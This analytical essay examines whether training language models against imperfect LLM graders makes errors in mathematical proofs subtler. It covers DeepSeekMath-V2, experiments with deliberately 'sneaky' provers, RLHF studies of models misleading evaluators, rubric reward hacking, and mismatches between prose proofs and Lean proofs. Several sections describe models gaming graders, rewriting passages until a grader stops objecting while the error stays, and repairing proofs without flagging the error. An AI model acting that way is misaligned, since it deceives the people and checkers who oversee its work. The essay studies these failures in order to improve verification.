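Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues generated 48 proofs of the two hardest problems they had chosen from the 2025 USAMO and asked GPT-5 to judge them. All 48 were wrong, so although GPT-5 rejected 85% of them, the seven it accepted were all wrong too. Neither giving GPT-5 a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgements solved the problem.

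### Repeated checks and revision

The failure of majority voting matters because a 50% detection rate can mean two things. The grader might detect each subtle gap half the time, in which case grading the proof again helps, or it might always detect the same half of the gaps and never the rest, in which case repeated grading doesn't help.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness that starts with 64 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. It then uses the criticisms to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks. If the checks were independent, a gap that the grader detects 5% of the time would pass all 64 checks about 4% of the time (0.95⁶⁴), and one that it detects 1% of the time would pass them more than half the time. The remaining gaps would be those that the grader almost never detects.

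Few such gaps seem to remain in the system's proofs for competition problems. Experts read its highest-scoring proofs and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam and full marks on five of the six 2025 IMO problems. When it failed, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

The Nemotron system's results at the 2026 IMO also reflect better on its graders than they first appear to. The panel that picks each submission ranks candidates and always returns one, so its choice of two failed proofs doesn't mean it judged them correct. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reports that the checks used during the search put the system's total at about 32 points. Since four proofs earned full marks, the other two problems can account for only about four of their fourteen points, compared with the two that the official graders awarded. The paper attributes the excess to a blind spot that the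 system's graders share with an independent jury of models. That may be right, but these proofs were mostly the best of a poor set of candidates, so they are weaker examples of false acceptance than two failures in six submissions suggest.

Revision, unlike filtering, can turn a wrong proof into a correct one. ProofCouncil's lead over ChatGPT alone in First Proof suggests that harnesses do achieve this. But criticism also shows the model which passage the grader objected to, and the model may rewrite that passage until the grader stops objecting but leave the error in place.

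### When the verdict is the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. If a grader assigns the scores, an error it misses receives the same reward as a correct step. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that when a language model was trained against an imperfect checker, its reward rose while its share of correct answers fell.

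Whether that happens depends on which errors the grader misses and whether the model can find any correct proofs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of a model's proofs are correct, 64% have a blatant error and 16% have only a subtle gap. The grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and catches errors at the same rates as before. In each round of training, the model learns to reproduce the mix of proofs that the grader accepted in the previous round.

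| Invented example | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader notices each gap half the time: correct | 20% | 69% | 82% | 90% |
| Grader notices each gap half the time: subtle gap | 16% | 29% | 18% | 10% |
| Grader always misses the same half: correct | 20% | 69% | 69% | 68% |
| Grader always misses the same half: subtle gap | 16% | 29% | 31% | 32% |

Blatant errors nearly vanish after one round, whether the grader misses subtle gaps at random or always misses the same ones. If the misses are random, subtle gaps become more common at first, then decline because correct proofs pass more often than proofs with gaps. If the grader always misses the same gaps, proofs with those gaps pass every time, while correct proofs pass only 95% of the time. Training then slowly favours the flawed proofs, even as the acceptance rate keeps rising.

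On a problem that the model can't solve, there are no correct proofs to reinforce. After one round of training, the mix of errors goes from 80% blatant and 20% subtle to 7% blatant and 93% subtle. The same training could therefore make a model more reliable on problems it can solve and make its errors on other problems harder to detect.

### Two experiments from 2024

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately produced subtle errors in solutions to grade-school maths problems with known answers. They rewarded a large model for solutions that a much smaller grader model rated highly. These had to be correct when the large model played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. After each round, they trained a new grader on a mixture that included the latest solutions.

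In early rounds, the sneaky solutions often had several obvious mistakes. Later ones tended to have a single local flaw, such as translating a phrase in the problem into the wrong equation. GPT-4 rated small portions of each solution, and over the rounds the average rating rose while the lowest stayed very low. This is a fairly direct measurement of errors becoming more isolated. People working under a time limit also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues describe the design of this pilot study as potentially flawed.

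The model was told to deceive, so the experiment shows how pressure from a grader can change errors, not how ordinary training changes them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to test the ordinary case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then trains a language model to score well with it. They used this method to train a model to answer questions about long stories. For programming, they instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because their human evaluators mostly wrote simple tests.

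Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
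| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. Their wrong arguments became more consistent, with subtle causal fallacies replacing obvious ones, and their wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. A model trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with this evidence. They found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. They also found that the reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. The original researchers told them that the limited information was part of the design, although the original paper doesn't mention it.

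In a rerun of one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. With the newer model but the stories cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The rerun didn't include the human study or the programming experiment, where the code also truncated about a third of the prompts.

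I think the criticism largely defeats the claim that standard training made these models misleading.

The results still fit the invented example. A model that can't work out the answer can raise its score only by sounding right, while one that has the whole story can raise it by answering correctly.

A more recent study found more wrongly credited work after training against a weak grader, but little change in the types of grading mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using an LLM to grade answers against a rubric. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited rubric items that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The types of grader mistake,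 such as crediting a claim that the answer only implied, kept almost the same proportions throughout. This counts against a general rule that training makes errors subtler, although these types don't show how visible each error was.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its grader

One remedy is to keep improving the grader as the model improves. Shao and colleagues had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a grader to list each proof's faults and predict its score, with a higher reward for closer predictions. But this grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. So they trained another model to rate whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and made that rating part of the grader's reward. The average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before.

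The additional check therefore deals with false alarms, not missed errors. To catch missed errors, Shao and colleagues run the grader many times on each new proof, confirm the faults it reports, and use the result as a label for training the next grader. If no run finds a genuine fault, they label the proof "correct". If every run missed a gap, the next grader would therefore be trained to accept the same gap. They say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

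The proof-writing model also has to assess its own work. If the grader gives the proof a score s, the model gives itself s′, and m rates the quality of its self-assessment from 0 to 1, then a properly formatted answer earns

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

If a proof has a fatal error and the grader catches it (s = 0), a model that admits the error can earn 0.24, while one that claims the proof is perfect earns nothing. If the grader misses the error and gives s = 1, a model that claims the proof is perfect can earn the full 1, while one that honestly scores it zero earns 0.76. The formula therefore rewards models for admitting errors the grader can find and penalises them for admitting errors it can't. Nemotron's developers largely copied this reward but dropped the self-assessment term, so their version has neither effect.

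The instructions also rule out full marks for a proof that cites a paper for a result without proving that result. This should discourage one source of hidden gaps, the misused citations that caused several First Proof submissions to fail.

A trained grader may still judge proofs by style more than correctness. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues trained one on human verdicts, and the share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54% on a set of competition proofs. On problems with a known final answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%. The researchers suspect that the grader had mainly learned to spot poor style, such as missing justifications. Superficial features can be surprisingly informative in such data. A rule that rejected any problem containing the word "triangle" and otherwise accepted proofs containing a row of three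 hyphens was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. A model trained against a grader that relied on such features could earn rewards through formatting.

Ospanov and colleagues propose training graders on automatically damaged proofs, which come with their errors already labelled.

### The case that training mostly helps

An imperfect grader can still teach a model real mathematics. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only four billion parameters against a modest LLM grader that had a detailed marking scheme for each problem. The model's scores on two sets of proof problems kept out of training rose along with the reward. The finished model also got 68% on olympiad problems with checkable final answers, where persuasive writing can't raise the score. Some of that ability came from imitating DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs before reinforcement learning began.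 Nemotron's developers saw a similar rise on 133 separate problems graded by GPT-5.5, which played no part in the reward.

Pressure to satisfy a grader can also make correct work easier to check. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. When they also rewarded a model for satisfying a grader, people judged its solutions more accurately and quickly over successive rounds of training, although it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. If proofs by current models are clearer for the same reason, readers should find gaps in them more easily.

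There is stronger evidence that models' proofs have improved than that models have learned to conceal errors, at least on problems they can solve. This is in doubt for hard problems, where correct proofs are rare and the grader has no reference solution.

### Telling the two effects apart

To measure the effect of filtering, a developer would have to keep the rejected attempts as well as the accepted ones. Experts could then compare the errors in all the attempts with those in the accepted ones. If subtle gaps are the most common errors only among the accepted proofs, filtering is the cause.

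To measure the effect of training, researchers would need a blind comparison of unfiltered proofs that the same model wrote for the same problems before and after it trained against a grader. If training makes the model better overall, both blatant errors and subtle gaps should become rarer. If training replaces blatant errors with subtle gaps, the gaps should become more common per hundred attempts, especially on problems the model still can't solve. If the model has learned to exploit its grader, the share of errors that grader catches should fall further than the share caught by an unrelated grader or a human expert.

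Outsiders could run this test now, because Nemotron's developers have released the general model, the version they trained further with reinforcement learning, and 200 new olympiad-level problems. One proof per problem from each version would give 400 proofs, slightly fewer than the 435 that experts marked for the ProofGrader study. The general model may already have trained against graders, so the comparison would show only the effect of the additional training.

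## Errors found in released papers and machine-checked proofs

Other mathematicians will build on the proofs in newly released papers, but readers usually have no reference solution to check them against. The number of errors readers report depends on how many people look and what they look for, so counts from released papers are lower bounds.

### Counterexamples to theorems in recent papers

*AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by ETH Zurich mathematician Tim Gehrunger, summarises a large search for errors in released papers. In this MathArena study, Gehrunger and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post work before peer review, and look for an explicit counterexample to each theorem. Every counterexample was then checked and given one of three grades.

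The mildest grade, "edge", means that the theorem is false as literally written but the author's intent is clear. For example, "every positive integer has a prime factor" fails for 1. A minor error is easy to fix. A major error requires the author to rework a central claim.

| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
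| Edge | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Edge cases as a share of all flagged papers | 43% | 56% |

Major errors fell by about three quarters, minor errors by nearly half and edge cases by about a fifth, so the remaining errors were milder on average.

Only two of the 137 later papers had major errors, but the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. At the old rate, about eight would have had them, and a count of two or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time. The evidence that flagged papers now contain milder errors is weaker. Only 54 of the later papers had any finding, and a difference as large as that between 43% and 56% would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

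Milder errors aren't necessarily harder to see, and the search did not measure how visible errors were. It also can't find a gap in the proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexample, so the survey would count a paper with such a gap as clean. First Proof's referees complained about gaps of this kind as well as false lemmas.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes an error in one of his own articles, published in 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 described the kernels of certain maps incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. A co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. Models flagged errors in five of the few dozen published papers that Castillo-Ramirez checked, and all five errors were real. Nobody knows how many errors they missed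 in the others. The 2023 error shows that human authors leave subtle gaps in refereed papers, so a subtle gap in a model's proof doesn't by itself show that the model is worse than people.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. More than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in the later period, but the published figures don't separate those papers from the rest. Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that some authors ran an AI check before posting and fixed what it found. The pattern fits this explanation, since an author who learns that a central theorem is false has to act, but may not bother if it only fails for n = 1.

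But acknowledged AI use can't explain the whole drop in major errors. If every paper that acknowledged AI had been free of major errors and the rest had kept the old rate, about 4.5% of papers would still have had a major error. Either many authors use AI checks without mentioning them, or something else contributed.

If authors did use similar models to check their drafts, the survey overstates the improvement. Suppose 10% of papers contain a major error and the model can find 60% of those errors. A survey using that model would report a rate of 6%. If every author then used the same model and fixed what it found, the next survey would report zero, though 4% of papers would still contain a major error. The same problem arises when a harness filters proofs with a grader. The survey's later sample therefore can't show how common errors missed by GPT-6.1 Sol are.

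Gehrunger also raises the possibility that models have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments. This is a smaller concern here than in studies of proof grading, because a model looking for a counterexample tests the theorem itself, and its result need not depend on how the proof is written. Gehrunger has some stake in the subject, as a researcher at one of the two universities behind ProofCouncil who recommends that authors run AI checks before posting.

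### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

Authorship is much clearer for the manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. An unreleased internal model produced them, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 722 papers address 372 open problems. OpenAI classified 63% of the problems as fully solved and reported results for special cases of another 27%.

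One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had not been able to rule out zeros in any vertical strip of the region where they might lie.

OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, so those results are proved. The other results rely on prose proofs, and OpenAI warned in a notice quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

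On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired fourteen other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

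The sign error invalidated the proofs, at least as written. It was probably also subtle, since a wrong sign usually looks as routine as a right one. But it was found within a day, so even subtle errors can be found quickly when many people are looking.

The withdrawn papers almost certainly had no complete formal proofs. A formal proof of the main theorem would have established the result despite any errors in the prose, and OpenAI could have corrected the text without withdrawing the paper. The fourteen repairs are harder to classify. OpenAI keeps a public log of changes, but a brief search found no study that sorts the repairs by type or severity, compares formalised results with the rest, or identifies who found each error. The search also found no tally later than 10 October.

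Of the 722 papers, 17 (2.4%) have been corrected or withdrawn. This isn't an error rate, because readers had had only four days to check the papers, and many are long and specialised. The zeta paper, for example, is 199 pages. The 2.4% also isn't comparable with the result of the survey of arXiv papers, because in that survey the same model looked for counterexamples in every paper.

Errors in such a release can also spread to papers that depend on the flawed result. A 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can decide if equations have rational solutions depends on two other new results from the release, and four papers cite the zeta result. Those four can rely on it because it has a Lean proof. An error in an unformalised result carries over to any paper that uses it, as happened with the two dependent papers withdrawn on 7 October.

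OpenAI also selected what it released. According to Leech and colleagues, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover fewer than a tenth of them. Any filtering by OpenAI could have made the remaining errors subtler on average, and outsiders can't measure the effect without the discarded attempts. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

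Researchers could fairly easily compare the release's purely AI-written papers with the mostly human papers of 2025 by running the arXiv survey's counterexample search on the release's unformalised theorems and grading severity the same way. The search would still miss gaps in proofs of true theorems, but it would show whether the model's false theorems fail only in edge cases or in central cases too.

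### What a formal proof rules out

A Lean proof consists of definitions, statements and instructions for deriving each statement from earlier ones. A relatively small program called the kernel checks every derivation against fixed logical rules. This prevents most of the errors that graders have found in prose proofs, whether blatant or subtle.

| Fault | Can it survive in a complete Lean proof? |
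|---|---|
| Unproved key claim | No, the proof is incomplete until every claim has a derivation |
| Circular argument | No, a derivation can't use the statement it is meant to establish |
| Fabricated citation | No, a lemma must be in the library or have its own proof |
| Theorem used outside its conditions | No, the proof must establish each condition |
| Formal statement that differs from the prose theorem | Yes |
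| Error in the accompanying prose proof | Yes |

The first four answers assume that the proof adds no axioms of its own. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reader can check this quickly.

Lean's kernel would have rejected ChatGPT's substitution of "every" for "almost every" in its proof about the randomly shaken string, because the two versions are different statements in Lean and one can't be used in place of the other. A human referee has to notice the missing word, but the kernel detects such a small difference as easily as a large omission.

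A proof checker would also reject the false proof that all horses have the same colour, at the step from one horse to two. But someone could make the proof compile by adding the hypothesis that any two horses have the same colour. The formal proof would then be valid but useless as evidence about horses, because the gap would have moved from the proof into the theorem's statement.

A machine-checked proof is still a large improvement for the reader, who has to check only the statement and its definitions instead of the whole argument. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. Leech and colleagues conclude that this leaves little room for a rigged statement. Someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the formal check.

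Other problems involve objects that the library doesn't yet contain, so the reader must also check new definitions. Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, for example, is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. It holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical cavity gives 4. A formal proof for convex solids would be correct but would not justify a paper's claim that the formula holds for every solid with flat faces.

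*AIProver* (2026), a system for translating mathematical research into Lean, checks for mismatches of this sort. A model goes through the prose theorem clause by clause and identifies the part of the formal statement that expresses each object, hypothesis, quantifier and conclusion. It then searches the formal statement for anything absent from the prose, such as an extra hypothesis or a fixed value where the theorem should cover all values. This second step would catch the added hypothesis about horses. The check depends on a model's judgement, so it doesn't have the certainty of the proof check.

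It helps if the people who write the formal statement aren't the ones trying to prove it. Epoch AI did this for most of a benchmark of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős, taking 50 formal statements from an existing Google project. It had an AI system formalise the other 18 and acknowledged that errors might remain in them. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. The formal theorems are proved, but they may not answer the famous questions they are meant to answer.

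### When Lean checks a different argument

A formal statement may match the prose theorem exactly while the two proofs differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 and the claim that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this wrong proof and asked for a version in Lean:

$$p(x)=(x-1)(x+1)^2\ge 0,\ \text{since both factors are nonnegative.}$$

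The factorisation is false because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The first factor is also negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation, p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), makes the claim obvious, and GPT-6 Astra used it in a Lean proof that compiled. That proof establishes the theorem but does not confirm the original argument.

According to Bastounis and colleagues, this happens because the model revises its Lean code until the code proves the formal statement, and nothing in that test requires the code to follow the prose. If a step in the prose is false, no faithful translation of it can compile, so the model has to prove the result another way, and the procedure encourages it to do so without flagging the error.

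Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches between the prose and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and do not claim that the prose is wrong, but they object to treating the code as a check of the prose.

The first mismatch concerns a lemma about solving the equation Nφ = F, where F is a smooth periodic function of two variables with average zero and N is the derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ by the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker.

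The paper's version nevertheless appears to be correct. It breaks F into waves indexed by pairs of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Solving for φ can enlarge the wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by about (1 + |k|)^m. The result is

$$(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}\,(1+|k|)\,(1+|k|)^{m}=(1+|k|)^{-3}.$$

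The number of pairs k at distance about r from the origin grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · r⁻³ = r⁻², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than necessary and gets a sum that converges faster. This mismatch doesn't affect the main theorem, but it would matter to anyone who used the sharper bound in another paper, believing that Lean had checked it.

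The second mismatch is more serious. To show that two solutions of a version of the equations must be identical, the paper bounds a term involving the difference between their pressures. Its bound depends on a quantity B, which measures the difference between the two velocities in a large region. The Lean bound also depends on A, which measures how sharply that difference varies from place to place. An inequality in the paper bounds B in terms of A, but not A in terms of B, so substituting it into the Lean bound does not give the paper's bound.

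The arguments also differ. The paper cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms for one kind of average. The Lean proof uses a different kind of average, for which the corresponding fact is much easier to prove, but this choice introduces the dependence on A. A Lean proof can therefore use a different argument because it is more convenient for the person or model writing it, even when nothing is wrong with the original.

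No counterexample could refute the paper's bound. If the two solutions are identical, as the lemma concludes, the term to be bounded is zero and the inequality holds automatically. The derivation could still contain a gap, which a reader would find only by working through it. This is an extreme case of the problem with the counterexample search, because proving the theorem guarantees that the intermediate claim is true but doesn't show that the written argument establishes it.

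Bastounis and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that no general method can guarantee faithful translation of mathematical text. Deciding what an ambiguous text means can require solving a hard computational problem, because whether an object is well defined may depend on the answer. They prove that such problems can be arbitrarily high in a standard hierarchy of difficulty, beyond the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve in general.

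This argument has limited practical force. Mathematicians prove theorems even though no algorithm can decide in general whether a mathematical statement has a proof. The accompanying comparisons show that people can detect unfaithful translations in particular cases, even in a very long paper. The examples support the main point better than the impossibility result does, because they show mismatches arising in ordinary use.

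A brief search found no published reply to Bastounis and colleagues, but *FaithSieve* (2026) meets part of their objection by using Lean more modestly, to check individual steps of a prose proof, such as an algebraic rewriting or a claim that a list of cases is complete. It treats a successful check as strong evidence only if the check concerns the right step and the formal statement means what the prose says. If every step passes, the argument that has been checked is the proof's own rather than a substitute. A person or program must still judge whether the formal statements match the prose, but doing this one step at a time should be easier than comparing whole proofs.

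Another option is to translate the finished Lean proof back into prose and publish that. Bastounis and colleagues reply that this translation might be unfaithful too. It might, but a reader who got stuck could at least check the corresponding Lean step, which may not exist if the prose and the Lean proof are unrelated.

Models may be able to do much of the comparison. GPT-6 Astra identified the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in about three minutes each, and Bastounis and colleagues then checked carefully by hand. Their prompts named the passage and expressed concern that the translation was unfaithful, so the exercise doesn't show how often the model would report a false mismatch. A fairer test would include lemmas that were translated faithfully.

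Formalisation could produce the record of errors that other studies lack. Whenever a model departs from the prose proof while writing Lean, it could record whether the prose step was false, lacked an argument or was merely awkward to formalise. People could then check the notes on false and unsupported steps. Because Lean checks every step, this would expose subtle gaps that readers miss, including gaps in proofs of true theorems. At present, when a model repairs an error, the only trace may be a mismatch between the prose and the Lean proof, which somebody has to look for.

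### DeMillo and Lipton on unread proofs

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to OpenAI's release on broader grounds. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticise and simplify the proof and use it elsewhere. They now argue that a company that releases hundreds of dense papers at once shifts the burden of checking them onto everyone else. Papers now take almost no effort to produce, but the attention needed to read them remains scarce.

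If the number of proofs grows faster than the number of readers, any count of errors will miss a larger share of them, even if each error is as easy to see as before. A blatant error in a paper nobody opens can go unnoticed for as long as a subtle gap in a paper that experts have studied.

They argue against machine checking on the grounds that the model may formalise the wrong question. This is a fair concern, but they identify no incorrect formal statement in OpenAI's release. They also predict that for truly interesting theorems, the definitions will never settle and formal provers will always report failure. OpenAI's results contradict that prediction, as do the machine-checked proofs of the four-colour theorem and the odd order theorem. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) cites those two proofs as examples of formal verification becoming part of ordinary mathematical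 practice.

DeMillo and Lipton also note that Lean runs on software and hardware that could contain faults. They report that AI tools exposed a series of bugs in Lean in the summer of 2026. Lean accepted several invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and an independent checker called Nanoda missed the errors because it had the same weaknesses. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one undetected false lemma in a shared library could in principle be used to prove any number of false theorems.

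The bugs show that Lean's acceptance of a proof is not an absolute guarantee that it is correct, and that two checkers can fail together, as two LLM graders can. But such failures are easier to contain than errors in prose, because once developers have fixed a bug, they can rerun the old proofs and see which ones relied on it. No comparable procedure exists for thousands of pages of prose. DeMillo and Lipton don't link any of OpenAI's formal proofs to these bugs, and there is no reason to treat those results as less than proved.

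They cite OpenAI's withdrawals as evidence that the automated process is fragile. But the known cause was a sign error, almost certainly in prose that Lean had not checked. The withdrawals are therefore evidence against trusting unformalised proofs and, if anything, support formal checking.

Their last argument is that a correct proof is nearly worthless if nobody can learn from it. Mathematicians value proofs for the methods they contain, and a machine's verdict shows only whether the theorem is true. A brief search found no direct reply, but other mathematicians had already made relevant points. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, values understanding highly but argues that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even when the proof isn't illuminating. Leech and colleagues report that the zeta result has already led to further work.

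At least some of the proofs also seem readable. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques, borrowed from ergodic theory, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". His reaction is hard to reconcile with the claim that the papers contain no ideas a person could use, though it was an impression from the first two days, and recognising a technique doesn't establish that a proof is correct.

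The older argument is easier to defend in a narrower form. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) says that the 1979 paper's central claim was about what makes mathematics trustworthy, not whether mechanical checking works, although many people think the success of proof assistants refuted the paper. Benjamin Friedman takes a similar position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this close to an appeal to authority and wants mathematicians to keep questioning results until they understand them.

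For unformalised proofs, that kind of questioning is still the main protection, and models' writing makes it harder. Idrissi, who regularly uses language models in everyday research, finds that they spend paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a turn of phrase. The mistakes that worry Idrissi most are an extra hypothesis that slips in, an unchecked compatibility condition, and a theorem applied where it doesn't hold, each surrounded by a lot of sensible mathematics. First Proof's referees made nearly the same complaints.

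DeMillo and Lipton propose that AI companies present one result at a time at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain it and answer questions. That would show whether anyone at the company understands the proof. The audience might well spot a false key claim or a badly chosen definition, but would be much less likely to catch a wrong sign deep in a long calculation, the error that invalidated three of the papers.
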